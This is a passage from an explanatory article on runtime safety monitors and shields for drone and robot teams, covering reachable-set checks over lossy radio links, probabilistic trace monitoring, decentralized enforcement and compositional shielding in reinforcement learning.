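| Average time to deliver a message | 1–3 ms | 300–600 ms |
| Messages that arrive | all, eventually | about 60% |

The slowest message took 2.8 seconds. Phillips and colleagues calculate that the on-board computer could compare sets with almost 4,000 other drones, but the radio network would fail with far fewer drones.

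When no message arrives, the software detects no collision and the drone flies on. Phillips and colleagues argue that if each message has a 40% chance of getting lost, the chance of losing five in a row is 0.4⁵, or about 1%. They derive a rule for the time between checks, (T + b)/4, where T is the horizon and b the delivery time. By their own definitions, the plus sign should be a minus. With a horizon of 4 seconds and a delivery time of 0.5 seconds, the published rule allows 1.125 seconds between checks, so the fifth message would be sent half a second after the collision. With the minus sign, it would arrive at the moment of impact. With the half-second interval they actually used, it arrives 1.5 seconds before the collision. The 1% figure also assumes that losses are independent, but a drone with a badly placed antenna may lose every message for a while.

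Phillips and colleagues do not report how often the drones braked unnecessarily. The planned mission contained no manoeuvre that should raise an alarm, so the flights provide little evidence about false alarms in busy traffic. In one case, the time budget did cause a false alarm. With 1 millisecond of computing, the boxes of two drones overlapped, but with 50 milliseconds, the boxes for the same situation were smaller and did not overlap.

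### Worst-case sets compared with probabilities

This method uses worst-case sets and no probabilities. It needs only limits, such as "the GPS error is at most 1.5 metres", and treats every value within them alike. A probabilistic check needs the probability of each error, which takes far more data to estimate. If a limit is wrong, for example because the GPS error is sometimes 3 metres, the guarantee doesn't hold at those moments, and the result doesn't show this.

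In dense traffic, the sets take up too much room. The table shows the size of one drone's box with the published margins, and roughly how many such boxes fit side by side into the 7,800 square metres of the test area:

| Flight | Box | Drones that fit |
|---|---|---|
| Hovering | 15 × 15 m | 34 |
| 5 m/s along one axis | 29 × 15 m | 17 |
| 10 m/s along one axis | 49 × 15 m | 10 |
| 10 m/s diagonally | 37 × 37 m | 5 |

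Eight drones flying at top speed could therefore trigger collision alarms even when their courses are safe. Diagonal flight is the worst case only because the boxes are aligned with the axes.

Two drones flying in line at 5 metres per second need 29 metres between them, even though their separation never changes, because the box covers all four seconds at once. Comparing their positions moment by moment would reduce this to 15 metres. Tran and colleagues compute sets this detailed, but the sets contain hundreds of boxes, too many to send, so each quadcopter transmits only the outer limits.

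A probabilistic check would let the drones fly closer together. Suppose the errors follow a normal distribution and stay within the margins 99.7% of the time. If the two drones fly in line 10 metres apart, the chance that the rear one has caught up after four seconds is about 0.03%. An hour contains 900 such stretches, though, and if each carried the same independent risk, the chance of a collision during the hour would be 24%.

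The average risk can also meet a limit when a small share of encounters is dangerous. If 99% of encounters are harmless and the other 1% are head-on, each with a 5% chance of a crash, the average risk is 0.05%, which meets a limit of 0.1%. Reachable sets would flag every head-on encounter, because they describe the drones' situation at that moment.

*Distributed Risk-Sensitive Safety Filters for Uncertain Discrete-Time Systems* (2025) describes a safety filter with an adjustable level of caution, from average-case to worst-case. In simulation, agents broke the safety rule less often as the filter became more cautious. Each agent has to know the state of the whole system, which limits the method to small teams.

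### Monitoring when some events go unobserved

Reachable sets deal with positions, but some rules concern the order of events. When a message is lost, a monitor checking such a rule is unsure what has happened. Suppose a drone may enter a corridor only after a control station has answered "go". The station answers "go" 70% of the time and "wait" 30%. The monitor misses the answer and then sees the drone enter.

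Ancona, Ferrando and Mascardi (2026), in *A New Syntax and Semantics for Probabilistic Trace Expressions*, propose a way to handle missed events. A trace expression is a formula that describes which sequences of events a system may produce. The probabilistic version adds the probability of each event wherever several could come next. When the monitor detects that it has missed an event, it continues with one hypothesis for each event that could have occurred, here "go" with weight 0.7 and "wait" with 0.3. The rules forbid the drone from entering after "wait", so once it enters, only the "go" hypothesis remains possible.

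Its weight stays at 0.7 instead of rising to 1, because the answer may have been "wait" and the entry a violation. However, the missing 0.3 is not the probability of a violation. If a drone told to wait enters anyway one time in 1,000, and a drone told to go always enters, the probability of a violation is 0.0003/0.7003, or about 0.04%. The operator can't calculate this without an estimate of how often drones disobey, which a description of correct behaviour does not contain.

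Ancona and colleagues also define a second way of counting, which also multiplies by the probability of the events the monitor saw. If a drone enters after 60% of "go" answers and turns back after the rest, the surviving hypothesis has weight 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. They prove that this method gives the same result as the standard calculation for hidden Markov models, which are Markov chains whose states an observer can only infer from signals.

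The number of hypotheses can grow quickly. If each missing event has two possible explanations, 20 in a row give about a million. Each event the monitor sees rules out the hypotheses that don't allow it. Ancona and colleagues also suggest splitting the monitor into several that each cover part of the system and can exchange information. In their example, a rover on Mars misses a broadcast from Earth and queries nearby rovers to find out what they received.

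The method requires every gap to stand for exactly one event. The rovers meet this requirement easily because a message is due every 30 minutes, but a drone monitor that loses contact for a minute cannot determine how many events it has missed. Ancona and colleagues have written a proof-of-concept program and plan real-world experiments.

Ancona and colleagues build on work by Stoller and colleagues, who used hidden Markov models to fill the gaps left when a monitor deliberately skips events to save computing time, and by Bauer and Falcone, who showed in 2012 how several local monitors could together check one temporal formula. Ancona and colleagues know of no earlier method that handles both gaps and distributed monitors. *Runtime Safety and Reach-avoid Prediction of Stochastic Systems via Observation-aware Barrier Functions* (Feng, An and Xu, 2025) covers moving systems without such discrete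 events. Its method does most of the calculation in advance, then updates bounds on the probability of staying safe as observations arrive.

### From reporting a violation to preventing it

Run-time enforcement changes what the system does, whereas a monitor only reports. In *Decentralized LTL Enforcement*, Gallay and Falcone (2021) attach an enforcer to each component. They require that the corrected behaviour not violate the rule, that the enforcers intervene only when a violation would otherwise occur, and that they change as little as possible.

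The third requirement takes a lot of communication. Suppose the rule is that either drone 1 lands or drones 2 and 3 both do, and all three would otherwise keep flying. The smallest correction is to land drone 1. To find it, the enforcers have to pass around every combination of choices, and there are 1,024 of these for ten drones with one yes/no choice each. In a version that needs less communication, each enforcer decides in turn. Drone 1 then keeps flying because the others can still satisfy the rule, so drones 2 and 3 both have to land. Both versions assume that every message arrives, and in order, but the radios in the outdoor trials fell far short of that.

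For each available action, a probabilistic shield computes the probability of a violation within the next few steps and blocks the action if that probability is too high. Shields often look only a few steps ahead because, over unlimited time, the probability of a collision is often 1 whatever the robot does.

Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2020), in *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems*, do this calculation while the robot moves. A robot in a corridor has no decision to make until the next junction, and the shield uses that time. It builds a small MDP of where the other robots might be by then, with probabilities for their choices. For each action at the junction, Storm then computes the lowest collision probability that the robot can still achieve if it chooses well afterwards. The shield allows action a if

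δ × risk(a) ≤ lowest risk of any action

where δ is between 0 and 1. Suppose turning left has a risk of 0.10, going straight 0.02 and waiting 0.015. With δ = 0.5 the shield allows risks up to 0.03 and blocks only the left turn. A fixed limit of 0.01 would block all three and leave the robot with nothing to do. The relative rule always leaves at least the safest action, but it doesn't make that action safe. If the lowest risk is 0.4, the same shield allows risks up to 0.8. If one action has no risk at all, the shield blocks every other action, however small its risk.

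Könighofer and colleagues tested the shield in a two-player version of the computer game Snake. With a horizon of up to 17 steps, every calculation took less than a second. The time grew exponentially with the horizon, and near 30 steps the average exceeded 10 seconds. With the shield, a player trained by reinforcement learning never lost through a collision and won about 96% of its games, compared with 54% without it. An earlier shield for a similar game computed all its answers in advance with a horizon of 10 and took about six hours to build.

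These results depend on knowing how the opponent behaves. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes a shield that, like PRISM-games, treats the other player as an adversary that makes the worst-case move. The shielded player learned to keep avoiding its pursuer. In another test, shields with a probability limit still allowed a few accidents during training.

### Two safe actions that are unsafe together

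Suppose drones 1 and 2 hover on opposite sides of a gap that is wide enough for one. If both enter, they collide with probability 0.5. From past flights, each drone's shield estimates a probability of 0.01 that the other drone enters at any given moment. It therefore calculates a collision risk of 0.005 and allows its drone to enter, because the limit is 0.01. But both drones are waiting for the same gust to pass, so they enter together and the actual risk is 0.5.

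A shield can avoid this by allowing an action only if it is safe whatever the other drone does. In the two-drone example in *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, this rule never lets either drone enter, although one could safely enter while the other waits. A central shield could permit this, but it has to control both drones. The paper instead has drone 2 commit to waiting, so drone 1's shield can let drone 1 enter. During training, a selection program tries different sets of these commitments, all proved safe in advance, and favours those that earn the team the highest reward.

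The paper tests this in six simulated environments. In three of them, including a warehouse, no set of separate shields could enforce the safety rule without promises. Where shields without promises were possible, adding promises raised the reward close to that of a central shield.

### When a warning comes too late

A warning is useless if every remaining action leads to a collision. The simplest cause is a short prediction horizon. In *Resolving Conflicting Constraints in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Layered Safety* (Choi, Aloor and colleagues, 2025), small Crazyflie quadcopters fly at up to 1 metre per second, brake at 0.5 metres per second squared and must stay half a metre apart. Each needs 1 metre to stop, so two that meet head-on and can only brake must start braking while they are at least 2.5 metres apart. A monitor that predicts half a second ahead first warns them at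 1.5 metres. The horizon has to be at least one second, plus any delay in computing and sending the warning.

Checks between pairs of drones can also fail because of a third aircraft, and a longer horizon does not fix this. A drone in a narrow corridor can escape one approaching drone by backing away, but it is trapped if another is coming from behind. This can happen even though each pair is safe by itself. Choi and colleagues show this with three simulated air taxis that all try to avoid each other and still come too close.

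One approach is to compute in advance every state from which a collision is unavoidable, and keep the aircraft out of those states. This took less than an hour for a pair of air taxis, but becomes impractical as more aircraft are added. Choi and colleagues instead prove that an aircraft can always avoid a collision if it is safe from each neighbour considered separately and at most one of them is within a certain distance. This distance is 1 metre for the Crazyflies and about 1.4 kilometres for air taxis, which cannot stop in mid-air. They train the aircraft to avoid being that close to two others at once. The proof covers one aircraft and its neighbours, so the neighbours could still get in each other's way while avoiding it.

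The program that calculates the contract shields starts with all states that satisfy the promises. It removes every state in which the shields cannot give each drone an action that keeps the team inside the set, whatever happens. Removing some states may leave others without a safe action, so the program repeats this step until there are no more states to remove. A team that starts inside the final set always has a safe action, as long as the model is right.

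Without communication, such a guarantee may be impossible. Yang and Yoshida (2026), in *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, gave each simulated robot a shield that uses only what the robot itself can see. The robots moved at random on a grid of 16 cells, nine of them blocked. Without shields, 73% of runs with two robots and 97% of runs with three ended in a collision. With shields there were none, but sometimes a shield had no action left that was certain to be safe:

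| Robots | Cells a robot can see in each direction | Shield runs out of safe actions | All robots reach their targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0% | 93% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 91% |
| 2 | 0 | 33% | 30% |
| 3 | 2 | 2% | 53% |
| 3 | 1 | 41% | 26% |

A more cautious shield never ran out of safe actions, but mostly because it kept the robots in place, and at most 6% of runs reached the targets. Better sensors helped much more. Yang and Yoshida also use PRISM to compute, from the shielded model, the lowest and highest probability that a shield will run out of safe actions under any robot policies, so an engineer can find out before the first flight how often the shields might fail.
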